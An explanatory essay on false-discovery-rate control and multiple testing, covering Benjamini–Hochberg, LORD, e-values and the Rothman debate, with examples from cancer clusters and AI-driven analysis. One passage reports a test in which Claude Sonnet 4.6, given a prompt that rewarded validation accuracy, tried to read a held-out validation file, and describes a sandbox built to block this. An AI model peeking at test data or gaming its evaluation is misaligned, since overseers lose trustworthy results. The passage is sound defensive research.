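Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, gave a simple way to keep the FDR at or below a chosen level, α. The analyst takes these steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest p-value the threshold k × α ÷ m.
3. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Report the findings with the k smallest p-values.

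Suppose an analyst makes ten tests and chooses an FDR of 5%, so that the thresholds rise in steps of 0.005.

| Rank (k) | P-value | Threshold | At or below it? | Estimated false share if the list stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | 4.8% |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.025 | No | 5.6% |
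| 6 | 0.040 | 0.030 | No | 6.7% |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.035 | No | 13% |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.040 | No | 26% |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.045 | No | 50% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.050 | No | 80% |

The fourth p-value is the last to meet its threshold, so the analyst reports four findings. Without a correction, six would be significant at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction, which uses a threshold of 0.005 for every test, would leave two.

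The last column shows the reasoning behind the thresholds, which relies on an estimate of the share of findings that are false. Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022), in *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, describe this estimate as deliberately high. If none of the ten effects existed, a cut-off of 0.019 would let through 10 × 0.019, or 0.19, false findings on average. Four findings pass that cut-off, so the estimated false share is 0.19 ÷ 4, or 4.8%. The true share should be lower, because some of the ten effects are presumably real. Adding the fifth finding would push the estimate above 5%.

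The analyst also reports a p-value that misses its own threshold if a larger p-value meets its threshold. If the third p-value had been 0.018, it would have exceeded its threshold of 0.015, but the analyst would still report it because the fourth one passes.

Benjamini and Hochberg also noted that the FDR equals the family-wise error rate when no effect is real. Every finding is then false, so the false share of a report is 100% if it contains any findings and zero if it contains none, and the average share is the probability of reporting anything. The procedure therefore gives the same protection as Bonferroni when there are no real effects, and it becomes more lenient as the number of real effects grows.

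### How the answer depends on the count

Suppose that the ten p-values came from a search of 200 tests, and the other 190 p-values lie evenly between 0.04 and 1. Each threshold is now 0.00025 times the rank. The smallest p-value, 0.001, is four times its threshold, the threshold for the fourth falls from 0.020 to 0.001, and no finding passes. This is the right result, because chance alone would put about eight of 200 p-values at or below 0.04, and this search produced six.

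The findings disappear well before the count reaches 200, as long as the additional p-values are all above 0.04.

| Tests in the search | Findings that survive at 5% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 |
| 11 or 12 | 3 |
| 13 to 25 | 2 |
| 26 to 50 | 1 |
| More than 50 | 0 |

An analyst who forgets three tests out of thirteen can report twice as many findings as the procedure allows. AI analysts often leave the number of tests out of the opening of their reports, and a reader who sees only the ten best p-values cannot repeat the correction. A partial count causes the same problem. EXPERIGEN's fixed correction covers only the refinements of one hypothesis. Sengupta and colleagues leave any wider correction to the Experimenter agent, which decides which hypotheses belong together.

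The count of tests can also leave out those run by other people. For example, the FDR correction of the 28 published papers on depression could not include links that people tested in the same health survey but never published.

### Tests that depend on one another

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but the tests in a search are rarely independent. Two overlapping circles on a map share cases, and an AI analyst may test income, education and occupation against the same disease. When tests depend on one another, false findings tend to occur together.

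Suppose an agent tests twenty versions of one variable, so similar that they all give the same p-value, and the variable has no real effect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, set to a false discovery rate (FDR) of 5%, accepts all twenty whenever that p-value is 0.05 or lower, because its threshold for the largest of the twenty p-values is 0.05. This happens in 5% of searches, so the FDR is still 5%. But the researcher sees either no false findings or twenty, and twenty consistent results look like strong confirmation.

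Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the original procedure still controls the false discovery rate under one kind of dependence, called positive regression dependency. Roughly, this means that when a test of a nonexistent effect gives an extreme result, the other tests become more likely to do so too. Overlapping areas on a map often behave like this. Areas that don't overlap can behave in the opposite way if the total number of cases is fixed, since a case in one area cannot also be in another.

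For tests with any other pattern of dependence, or an unknown one, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. With ten tests the divisor is 2.93, so the first two thresholds fall to 0.0017 and 0.0034, and only one of the ten findings above survives. Bonferroni, which is also valid under any dependence, would keep two. With 1,000 tests the divisor is about 7.5, so the Benjamini–Yekutieli thresholds are looser than Bonferroni's only if at least eight findings pass. The procedure is useful for searches with many real effects but does little for those that turn up two or three.

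A scan statistic avoids this choice by repeating the whole search on simulated maps with the same overlapping windows, but the list of windows must be fixed.

### Hypotheses that arrive one at a time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but an AI analyst often chooses each hypothesis after seeing the last result. If the analyst applies the procedure after ten tests and gets four findings, two of them may disappear when it is applied again after thirteen tests, even though their p-values haven't changed. By then, a company may have redesigned its website or a researcher may have published, and neither can easily be undone. Online testing procedures make a final decision on each hypothesis as it arrives, without knowing how many will follow.

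The simplest online method, alpha-spending, splits α in advance into one share for each future test, with the shares adding up to no more than 0.05. It controls even the family-wise error rate, but the shares have to shrink towards zero, so later hypotheses have almost no chance of reaching significance.

Foster and Stine proposed a more flexible error budget in 2008, which statisticians call alpha-wealth. Each test uses up some of the budget, which is partly restored when the analyst makes a discovery. Discoveries can make room for more tests because the FDR is a share of the findings, so a longer list can contain more false ones without exceeding 5%.

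LORD (Levels based On Recent Discovery), which Javanmard and Montanari devised, is a widely used procedure of this kind. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses a version that sets the threshold for test number t as

α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (α − W₀) × (the sum of γ_(t − τ) over all earlier discoveries)

Here α is the target FDR, W₀ is the starting budget and τ is the position of an earlier discovery in the sequence. The γ values are a fixed series of shares that sum to at most 1. Sargsyan's first five are about 0.0535, 0.0116, 0.0099, 0.0082 and 0.0070. The first term allocates the starting budget across tests at a falling rate. The second adds α − W₀ for each discovery and allocates it on the same schedule, beginning with the next test.

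Sargsyan illustrates the formula with made-up p-values for an AI system that tries five ways to improve a program for classifying wines. The target is 0.05 and the starting budget is 0.005, so each discovery adds 0.045 to the budget.

| Test | Proposed improvement | P-value | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A different type of model (RBF kernel) | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Discovery |
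| 2 | Rescaling the inputs | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | Not significant |
| 3 | Adjusting the penalty for complexity | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Discovery |
| 4 | A polynomial model | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | Not significant |
| 5 | Dropping some inputs | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | Not significant |

The first threshold is 0.0535 × 0.005, or 0.00027. The first test passes, so the second threshold is 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.045 × 0.0535, or 0.00247, about nine times higher. The second test fails, and the third threshold falls to 0.00057 because the reward from the first discovery is now one step older. The third test passes, so the fourth threshold includes rewards from both discoveries and rises to 0.00290. An uncorrected analysis would also have reported the second test, whose p-value was 0.048. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to all five tests at the end, would have made the same two discoveries as LORD.

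The result depends on the order of the tests. A p-value of 0.0005 would have counted as a discovery if it had come third, but not first. Worse, a long run without discoveries lowers the threshold sharply. After 99 failures, the threshold for the hundredth test would be about two in a million, whereas the Bonferroni threshold for each of a hundred tests would be one in two thousand. Robertson and colleagues call this "alpha-death". The opposite problem, "piggybacking", occurs when a run of discoveries raises the thresholds so far that weak findings pass. The FDR over the whole sequence stays within its limit, but many of the recent findings may be false.

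Alpha-death would be a serious problem for a search that finds as few real effects as cancer cluster investigations have. Online procedures also perform poorly when there are few tests. Robertson and colleagues applied several to the seven published comparisons from STAMPEDE, a long-running trial of prostate cancer treatments. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure yielded two discoveries, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.006. LORD++, an improved version of LORD that gives a larger reward for every discovery after the first, yielded none.

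The online methods do much better when there are many tests and many real effects. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium switches off one mouse gene at a time and records how the animals differ. Robertson and colleagues took 172,328 p-values for whether a gene affected a trait, and another 172,328 for whether that effect differed between males and females.

| Method | Gene effects reported | Sex differences reported |
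|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35,575 | 20,887 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 12,907 | 2,084 |
| LORD++ | 8,517 | 1,193 |
| Fixed threshold of 0.0001 | 4,158 | 969 |
| Alpha-spending | 795 | 60 |

If no gene had any effect, an uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would still produce about 8,600 findings in each column. Up to two-fifths of the 20,887 sex differences could therefore be due to chance. Because LORD++ decides one hypothesis at a time, it reported about a third fewer gene effects than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The true effects in the mouse data are unknown, so nobody can say how many of the extra findings were real.

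These p-values are not independent either, and the proof for LORD assumes that they are, at least where there is no real effect. According to *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021), the guarantee also holds under positive, local dependence, where only neighbouring tests in the stream are related. Robertson and colleagues treat shared databases as the hardest setting, because different researchers test overlapping data and the pattern of dependence is unknown. An AI analyst that returns to one dataset hundreds of times faces much the same problem.

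### Making the count part of the software

An online procedure controls false discoveries only if the program calls it. Sargsyan points out that existing software libraries calculate the LORD thresholds correctly but do not stop an AI agent's code from ignoring them. The proposed system prevents this with a main program written in Haskell, a programming language whose compiler rejects code that breaks declared rules. One function runs the experiment, receives the p-value, calculates the threshold from the history of discoveries, makes the decision and updates the budget. The program has no other way to test a hypothesis, so the agent cannot run a test and leave it out of the count.

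Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were real, and repeated the simulation 100 times. Testing each hypothesis at 0.05 without correction found 64% of the real effects, with a false discovery rate (FDR) of 41%. LORD found 29% of the real effects, with an FDR of 1.1%. The table below converts these percentages to counts and adds two rows calculated from the simulation's assumptions.

| Method | Real effects found, out of 200 | False findings | FDR |
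|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 128 | 90 | 41% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg (calculated) | 79 | 4 | 4.5% |
| LORD | 58 | Fewer than 1 | 1.1% |
| Bonferroni (calculated) | 41 | Almost none | 0.1% |

LORD found fewer than half as many real effects as the uncorrected analysis, but almost all the effects it reported were real. It also found far fewer real effects than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, partly because Sargsyan used a version that is more cautious than LORD++. The simulated p-values were valid and independent by construction, so the simulation tests the corrections for multiple testing, not the quality of an agent's statistics.

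The second part of the system keeps the p-values valid. If an agent has already seen the data that will test its hypothesis, the p-value will be too low and no correction can fix it. The main program therefore writes a rigid Python script around the agent's code. The agent receives only the exploration data, which it can search freely because they do not enter the p-value. The script then locks the agent's result, loads the validation records for that hypothesis and runs the test. Each hypothesis has its own validation records, so the outcome of one test cannot influence another through shared data.

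The choice of test matters as much as the correction. On the wine data, Sargsyan first used a common test that treats thirty overlapping samples as independent. Three of the five improvements had p-values below 0.0001 and passed their LORD thresholds. A valid test on separate records gave p-values between 0.125 and 1, so none passed. When Sargsyan applied both tests to cases with no real difference, the flawed test gave significant results at the 0.05 level 37% of the time, and the valid test 4.9% of the time.

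An agent might still open the validation file directly. To prevent this, Sargsyan built a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the file does not exist. In the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about a hundred programs, half for the wine data and half for a private synthetic dataset. The prompt rewarded only accuracy on the validation data and told the model to load any such data it could find. All the programs that ran tried to read the file. These attempts all succeeded without the sandbox and all failed inside it. When the prompt gave ordinary instructions and the file's location, no program tried to read it.

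The system is still incomplete. The main program does not yet call the sandbox, so in the wine example the separation depends on the agent's code using only the data it receives. The sandbox also cannot hide public data such as the wine dataset, which comes with a popular software library. An agent could also choose a weak baseline and make any change look like an improvement. The proofs are incomplete too. Sargsyan used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify that LORD controls the marginal FDR, which is the average number of false findings divided by the average number of findings. For the full FDR, the checked proof covers only thresholds that do not respond to earlier discoveries. LORD was designed for thresholds that do respond, and that case still depends on the original proof by Javanmard and Montanari.

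Testing each hypothesis on separate validation records also requires a lot of data. Splitting 100,000 records among 2,000 hypotheses would leave 50 for each test. Most health datasets are too small for that, and a cancer cluster with five cases has too few to divide.

### Evidence as a bet

An agent that tests a false hypothesis in five independent ways and stops at the first p-value below 0.1 has about a 41% chance of wrongly finding support for it. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if there is no real effect.

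Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, explain an e-value as the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler does not gain on average and has at most a one in twenty chance of turning $1 into $20 or more. An e-value of 20 therefore corresponds to a significance level of 0.05, and an e-value of 10 to 0.1. The gambler can bet the money again on the next test, so the evidence from successive tests multiplies, and can stop at any time without invalidating the result.

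An analyst can convert a p-value into an e-value with the formula e = κ × p^(κ − 1), for any κ between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. With κ at 0.5, the formula becomes 0.5 ÷ √p. This conversion is conservative. A p-value of 0.05 becomes an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach an e-value of 10.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, an AI system that uses e-values to test hypotheses. A user supplies a hypothesis that is too general to test directly, such as "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", an immune signalling protein. One agent derives a narrower claim that the data can test. It sees only the names and descriptions of the data tables, so it cannot pick tests based on promising numbers. A separate check discards claims that are not relevant enough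 to the hypothesis, and a second agent runs the analysis and returns a p-value. The system converts the p-value to an e-value, multiplies it into a running product, and stops when the product reaches 1 ÷ α or the budget of tests runs out.

| Round | What the agent tested for ZAP70 | P-value | E-value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact with proteins in the Interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
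| 2 | Activity that rises and falls with the pathway's genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Effects of genetic variants that change ZAP70's activity | No result | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Rare variants of ZAP70 and related immune traits | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

At α = 0.1 the total must reach 10, so the system accepted the hypothesis after the fourth round. Huang and colleagues give only the p-values and running totals for the other three rounds. The final total implies that the third attempt, which produced no p-value, halved the stake, as a p-value of 1 would have. An agent therefore cannot raise its total by running tests that fail.

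Each attempt tries to refute the null hypothesis that ZAP70 has no such role. A successful refutation supports the user's hypothesis, and a failed one only reduces the total. The method is valid only if every narrower null is true whenever the main null is true. That condition could fail in the second round, because ZAP70 and the genes of the Interleukin-2 pathway are active in immune cells. Their activity would rise and fall together with the number of those cells in a tissue, even if ZAP70 regulated nothing.

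Huang and colleagues measured the error rate by shuffling the columns of their datasets so that no real relationships remained. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an error limit of 10%, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses on three benchmarks and 58% to 64% of the true ones. A version that used a traditional method to combine the p-values accepted 17% to 31% of the false hypotheses. Because shuffling also removes associations due to confounding, these rates measure protection against chance alone.

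The guarantee also depends on the language model. On the Interleukin-2 benchmark, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and 3% with OpenAI's o1. Without the relevance check, the Sonnet version accepted 34%. The agent's most common mistake was misinterpreting a p-value, which accounted for 36% of the errors Huang and colleagues classified.

POPPER limits the error rate for one hypothesis at a time. If a user submitted 1,000 false hypotheses at α = 0.1, the system could accept up to 100 of them on average. Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate to future work.

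### Auditing the behaviour of AI models

Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to control the FDR in another kind of automated search, in which AI companies use language models to audit other models. The auditing agent sends the target model many prompts, looks for patterns in the answers and reports them, for example that the model writes longer recipes in French than in English. An agent that sees three long French recipes may report a pattern that does not exist, much as a resident may see a cluster in three cancer cases.

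Researchers tested five existing methods for finding patterns in a model's behaviour. They used two text tasks and three image tasks, such as whether an image generator favours cats of a certain colour or right-handed people, and checked each reported pattern by sending the target model 100 new queries. The estimated false discovery rate ranged from about 40% to 95%. The simplest method, asking the target model to describe its own behaviour, produced an average of 7.5 reported patterns per run on the text tasks, of which only about one held up.

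The first remedy was to use half of the queries to find patterns and the other half to test them on new answers, then apply eBH, the e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With K hypotheses, eBH reports the k largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th e-value is at least K ÷ (k × α). With 20 hypotheses and a target of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 200, but if five findings pass together, each needs only 40. Unlike the original procedure, eBH is valid under any kind of dependence, which suits audits because many behaviours are related.

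The correction brought the false discovery rate (FDR) down to around the 10% target on average, but it also removed 36% of the true discoveries. The FDR stayed higher on some tasks, including handedness, where it was still 29% for the self-description approach. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were too loosely worded for a valid test.

The second remedy concerns K, the number of hypotheses. Standard eBH requires the analyst to fix K in advance, because an agent that stopped searching as soon as it had a strong result would otherwise have a smaller K and an easier threshold. An analyst who is unsure how many hypotheses the agent will test has to choose a large K and lose power. The new method, DISCO, uses the number the agent actually tested. To make this valid, its main version restricts what the agent can see. When choosing the next hypothesis, the agent sees only the broad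 category of each e-value, not the target model's answers. It also has to stop testing a hypothesis after three rounds or once the e-value reaches 50. A second version shows the agent more but has a weaker guarantee.

Averaged over both versions, DISCO made about 7 verified discoveries per run on both the text and the image tasks. The closest alternative with a fixed count made about 4 on each. Both methods had an average measured false discovery rate of 1% or less. A behaviour that passes may still be specific to the way the agent wrote its prompts, a question Madras and colleagues leave for later research.

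An auditor who suspects a pattern can collect new data within minutes by asking the target model another hundred questions. A health department searching existing records would have to wait years for new cancer cases.

### What FDR control does not promise

An FDR of 5% is an average over many searches. The four findings in the first example could all be true or all be false, and the procedure does not identify the false ones. The risk also varies within a list. In Sargsyan's simulation, the Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off would be a p-value of about 0.002, and 4.5% of the findings below it would be false. Among findings right at the cut-off, about 24% would be false, while those with much smaller p-values would almost all be real. A reader who takes 5% as the risk for the weakest finding on a list will usually underestimate that risk.

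An agent can also loosen the threshold by including associations that everybody knows. Suppose the analyst in the first example had also tested ten obvious relationships, such as age and grey hair, and all ten had tiny p-values. The obvious findings would take the first ten ranks among 20 tests. The p-value of 0.040 would rank sixteenth, where the threshold is 16 × 0.05 ÷ 20, or exactly 0.040, so all six doubtful findings would pass instead of four. The procedure would still control the FDR for the full list of sixteen, but that guarantee would not cover the six new findings alone.

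None of these procedures deals with causes, because the null hypothesis is usually that two things are unrelated. An association due to confounding, such as the one between "I ask unanimous consent" and Republican speakers, therefore counts as a true discovery. Similarly, an agency that applied one of them to every area in a state would get a list of places where most of the excesses were real, but it would not learn what caused them.

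## How strict the threshold should be

Every procedure in the previous section sets a stricter threshold as the number of tests grows, so it removes some real effects along with the chance ones. Many epidemiologists reject that trade-off. Kenneth Rothman, who had argued at the 1989 cluster conference that people learn little from studying single clusters, made the best-known case against such adjustments in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990).

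### Rothman's case against adjustment

Rothman argued that the usual reason for adjusting for multiple comparisons is a "universal null hypothesis", under which chance is the first explanation for whatever appears in the data. He thought this contradicted the basic premise of empirical research, that nature follows regular laws that people can discover by observation.

*Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) describes Rothman's view that adjusting for multiple tests also presumes that nobody would want to investigate something chance could have caused. He held that chance is not a scientific explanation, that researchers should try to understand every unusual finding, and that being misled now and then is part of trial and error. On this view, the street with five cancer cases where one was expected keeps its p-value of 0.4%, no matter how many other streets the health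 department has examined.

Rothman (2014), in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, took a less absolute position. He argued that adjusting for multiple comparisons would make sense if scientists studied random numbers, because every significant result would be a false positive. Experiments on psychic phenomena may be close to that situation, but studies of how drugs affect the body are not, and searches for genetic variants linked to a disease may fall in between. Rothman called it absurd to reduce one type of error by increasing the other without estimating how common and how harmful each is. He preferred a Bayesian approach, in which researchers decide how credible an association is before they see the data and then update that judgement.

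Other epidemiologists agreed with Rothman. Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, called the concern with multiple comparisons unwarranted and complained that people question findings because of their context rather than the methods that produced them. Rothman's paper also became a standard excuse for making no adjustment. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, lists nine papers that cite it for this purpose in an identical sentence.

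### The replies

Frane points out that adjusting for multiple comparisons does not require believing that every result is due to chance. If only two of the null hypotheses are true, the probability of at least one false positive without adjustment is almost twice the chosen threshold.

Rothman also complained that adjustment "shields some observed associations from more intensive scrutiny" by labelling them as chance. Frane replies that a non-significant result means only that the evidence so far is too weak to reject the null hypothesis, and researchers can still collect more. That is correct, but it helps only if someone collects more, and a health department with a long list of significant results is unlikely to start with the non-significant ones.

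Frane also objects to Rothman's comparison between drugs and psychic phenomena, because adjustment corrects for the number of tests, not for doubts about their subject. Even a single positive test of telepathy would deserve scepticism. However, the probability that a finding is real depends on how plausible it was beforehand as well as the number of tests, so Rothman's question about plausibility still needs an answer.

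Geneticists set their threshold from experience. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, they tested suspected disease genes one at a time, and other researchers could reproduce few of the results. Pawitan and Sjölander point to selective publication, which also affects the NHANES papers. When geneticists later began testing millions of variants in a single study, they adopted a threshold of 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by a million. They accept that this misses real signals because they remember how much work the false leads wasted. Even so, they don't correct for every test they run. They usually correct separately for each disease or trait, however many they study.

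### How the base rate changes the answer

The base rate is the share of the hypotheses examined that are true. Suppose a search covers 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. At a threshold of 5% with 80% power, it finds 8 of the 10 real effects. It also flags 5% of the 990 false hypotheses, or about 50, so 14% of its findings are real. With 20% power, it finds 2 real effects and still flags about 50 false hypotheses, so 4% of its findings are real.

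At a threshold of 0.1% with 40% power, the search finds 4 real effects and about 1 false one. About 80% of its findings are real, but it misses 6 of the 10 real effects. Reaching 40% power at that threshold takes about 18% more data than reaching 80% power at the 5% threshold, so the table also shows the results of applying stricter thresholds to the same data, calculated with the standard normal approximation.

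| Data | Threshold | Power | Real effects found, out of 10 | False findings | Share of findings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5% | 80% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Strong | 1% | 59% | 6 | 10 | 37% |
| Strong | 0.1% | 31% | 3 | 1 | 76% |
| Strong, with 18% more records | 0.1% | 40% | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Weak | 5% | 20% | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Weak | 1% | 7% | Fewer than 1 | 10 | 7% |
| Weak | 0.1% | 1.5% | Almost none | 1 | 13% |

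A stricter threshold turns a mostly false list of findings into a mostly true one only when the data are strong. With weak data, even a threshold of 0.1% would leave seven out of eight findings false, and the search would miss nearly all of the real effects.

If 500 of the 1,000 hypotheses were true instead, the strong data would yield 400 real effects and 25 false ones at the 5% threshold. Tightening the threshold to 0.1% would remove nearly all of the false findings but also lose 244 of the real ones. Rothman's advice therefore suits research where true hypotheses are common, and the geneticists' threshold suits research where they are rare. Much of the dispute is about how common true hypotheses are among those a researcher tests.

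The base rate of real causes seems to be low for residential cancer clusters. Only one of the 428 community investigations in the 2012 review found a clear cause, so even 1% may be too high an estimate, although investigators could have missed some causes. The base rate for an AI analyst depends on how it chooses hypotheses. An agent that tests every pair of columns in a dataset will probably have a lower base rate than one that tests only relationships with a plausible mechanism.

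### Shrinking the estimates

Greenland and Robins replied to Rothman in 1991 with empirical-Bayes methods, which adjust the estimates instead of the threshold. When researchers estimate hundreds of relative risks, the estimates are more spread out than the true risks because each contains random error. Empirical-Bayes methods use the data to work out how much of the spread is real. They then pull each estimate towards the average, a step called shrinkage, and move the least precise estimates furthest.

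Steenland, Bray and colleagues (2000), in *Empirical Bayes Adjustments for Multiple Results in Hypothesis-generating or Surveillance Studies*, applied the method to a study that linked census records on the occupations of about 10 million people in four Nordic countries to cancer registries. They limited the analysis to manual workers and craftsmen, which left 642 SIRs for men, each for one occupation and one cancer. The adjustment uses the logarithm of the SIR:

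adjusted ln SIR = w × ln SIR + (1 − w) × average ln SIR, where w = V ÷ (V + S²)

Here V is the estimated variance of the true risks, and S² is the variance of the individual estimate. For men, V was 0.019, which implies that 95% of the true SIRs lie between 0.78 and 1.28. The table shows three of the results, with weights calculated from the published confidence intervals.

| Occupation and cancer | Original SIR (95% interval) | Weight on its own data (w) | SIR after shrinkage |
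|---|---|---|---|
| Miners, lung | 1.37 (1.27–1.48) | 93% | 1.34 |
| Plumbers, pleura | 3.21 (2.52–4.09) | 55% | 1.96 |
| Chimney sweeps, liver | 2.17 (1.06–4.43) | 12% | 1.12 |

The links for miners and plumbers, which researchers already suspected, remained significant after shrinkage. Nobody had suspected a link between chimney sweeping and liver cancer, and its imprecise estimate was no longer significant after shrinkage.

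Before any adjustment, 84 of the 642 SIRs were significantly raised, but chance alone would produce about 16. Shrinkage left 62, and a Bonferroni correction would have left 18. Steenland and colleagues expect the estimates chosen after shrinkage to predict future results better than those chosen with a Bonferroni correction or no adjustment. They think lifestyle differences between occupations, which shrinkage cannot correct for, explain some of the remaining excesses.

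Shrinkage also addresses the overstatement of effects, which stricter thresholds make worse. In the weak data described above, the true effect is about 1.1 times the standard error, but an estimate must reach 1.96 times the standard error to pass the 5% threshold. Any result that passes therefore overstates the true effect by at least 75%. At the 0.1% threshold, the smallest passing estimate would be nearly three times the true effect.

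However, the formula assumes that the true risks follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so it treats a very extreme result as mostly error. The four liver cancers at the Kentucky vinyl chloride plant were about 2,000 times the expected number, even on a cautious estimate. With the Nordic value of V, the formula would shrink that ratio to about 1.7. Steenland and colleagues also excluded every SIR based on five or fewer cases, which would have ruled out a cluster of four. They suggest that researchers present the original and adjusted figures together, which would at least let a reader notice an extreme value.

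### What the federal guidelines advise

Foster and colleagues leave the choice of threshold open. They describe a stricter level of 1% for analysts who compute many SIRs, and cite Rothman's 1990 paper for the alternative of keeping 5% and considering the number of tests when interpreting the results. They also advise that statistical significance should not decide whether an investigation continues.

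The 1% level would make real hazards in small areas much harder to detect. On a street where one case is expected, significance would require five cases instead of four, and the chance of detecting a doubled risk would fall from 14% to 5%. Suppose a city has 1,000 such streets and the risk is doubled on ten of them. Testing at the 5% level would flag about 19 ordinary streets and one or two with a real hazard. Testing at the 1% level would flag about four ordinary streets and, about half the time, none with a real hazard.

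Keeping the 5% level leaves the correction to the epidemiologist's judgement, and Foster and colleagues do not explain how to make it. An epidemiologist with one significant SIR out of twenty can easily remember that chance would produce about one. It is much harder to judge which of 60 significant results to believe when chance would produce about 50.

The same guidelines encourage health departments to search their cancer registries routinely, which makes lists of that length more likely. A state that monitors 20 cancers in 50 counties computes 1,000 SIRs in each round. If no county had an unusual risk, up to 50 would be significant at the 5% level and up to 10 at the 1% level. About half of these would reflect unusually low rates, which an agency looking for hazards could set aside.

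Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) would be a compromise. *A comparative analysis of aspatial statistics for detecting racial disparities* refers to a small simulation of disease mapping in which FDR control found significantly more of the meaningful clusters, while family-wise corrections missed a large share of them. But Frane warns that FDR control cannot replace family-wise control everywhere, and criticizes Glickman and colleagues for arguing in 2014 that family-wise control is unimportant.

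### What each error costs

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, argue that every method that produces a decision contains an assumption, stated or not, about how serious errors are. The Bonferroni correction suits searches in which true effects are very rare, false positives are so much worse than false negatives that a power of a few percent is acceptable, and everyone with a stake in the result agrees on how serious the errors are. Greenland and Hofman therefore advise readers of any dispute about adjustment to ask who gains from each recommendation. In a cluster investigation, a company that residents suspect of pollution would benefit from a strict threshold, and the residents would probably prefer a loose one.

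With the strong data in the earlier table, loosening the threshold from 0.1% to 5% yields about five more real effects and about 49 more false leads, or about ten false leads for each additional real effect. With the weak data, it yields about 26 false leads for each additional real effect.

Whether ten false leads are too many depends on what it takes to follow them up. An epidemiologist can often dismiss a lead with little work, by checking whether the diagnoses are correct or whether a new screening programme explains the rise. But if each lead prompts a case-control study, with interviews and environmental sampling, ten false ones could use up years of a department's budget. Steenland and colleagues likewise argue that the value of adjustment depends on the cost of following up false positives.

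Missing a carcinogen can also do great harm. Once investigators had identified vinyl chloride as the cause of the Kentucky cancers, the stricter exposure limit nearly eliminated new cases among workers. A later search may still find a hazard that a strict threshold misses. If each round of monitoring uses new cases and has a 31% chance of detecting the hazard, the chance of detecting it within five rounds is about 85%. But Foster and colleagues note that epidemiologists usually calculate cancer rates over five or ten years, so five rounds would take at least 25 years, and people would be exposed throughout.

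An agency should follow up a lead if the probability that it is real exceeds the cost of the check divided by the benefit of finding a real hazard. If finding a real hazard is worth twenty times the cost of a check, any lead with more than a 5% chance of being real is worth checking. The average lead from the strong data at the 5% threshold has a 14% chance of being real, so it qualifies, but the average lead from the weak data does not.

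A list in which 86% of the findings are false can therefore be useful to researchers who will check them, because checking removes most of the false ones. If they test all 58 leads again on new data, with the same threshold and power, about six real effects and two or three false ones will pass. About 72% of the findings that pass both rounds are real. The two rounds together miss fewer than four of the ten real effects, while a single test at the 0.1% threshold misses seven. The second round also needs data on only 58 hypotheses instead of 1,000.

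Public warnings need a much lower FDR, because people may act on them before anyone has checked the finding. If the agency announced all 58 leads, it would needlessly alarm about 50 communities and might turn residents against harmless employers or water supplies. Pawitan and Sjölander suggest that scientists may worry more about missing a discovery, while the public dislikes being misled and may lack the patience to treat a result as provisional.

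The list also has to be short enough to use. *Large scale meta-analysis of preclinical toxicity data for target characterisation* describes a search for links between drug targets and effects on tissues, meant to suggest hypotheses for later research. Without adjustment, 364 associations were significant, but only 38 passed a Bonferroni correction. The paper favours FDR control because researchers need a list they can realistically pursue, and the Bonferroni list could omit relevant associations.

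### Whether Rothman's argument applies to AI analysts

Greenland and Hofman accept that researchers can rely on informal judgement instead of formal adjustment when a study asks one focused question, tests a few closely related hypotheses and reports all the results with equal emphasis. A reader can then consider the results together. They call the lack of formal adjustment "wildly impractical in large-scale searches", where people can't judge the effects of multiple testing by intuition.

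Rothman's advice works best for the reader Rothman describes, who sees the associations that came to nothing alongside the striking one. This is an inference from the argument, but it would explain how Rothman could object both to adjusting p-values and to drawing a cluster's boundary around cases already noticed. A published table of ten associations shows the reader what the researchers compared, whereas residents who report a cluster cannot show anyone the streets where they noticed nothing.

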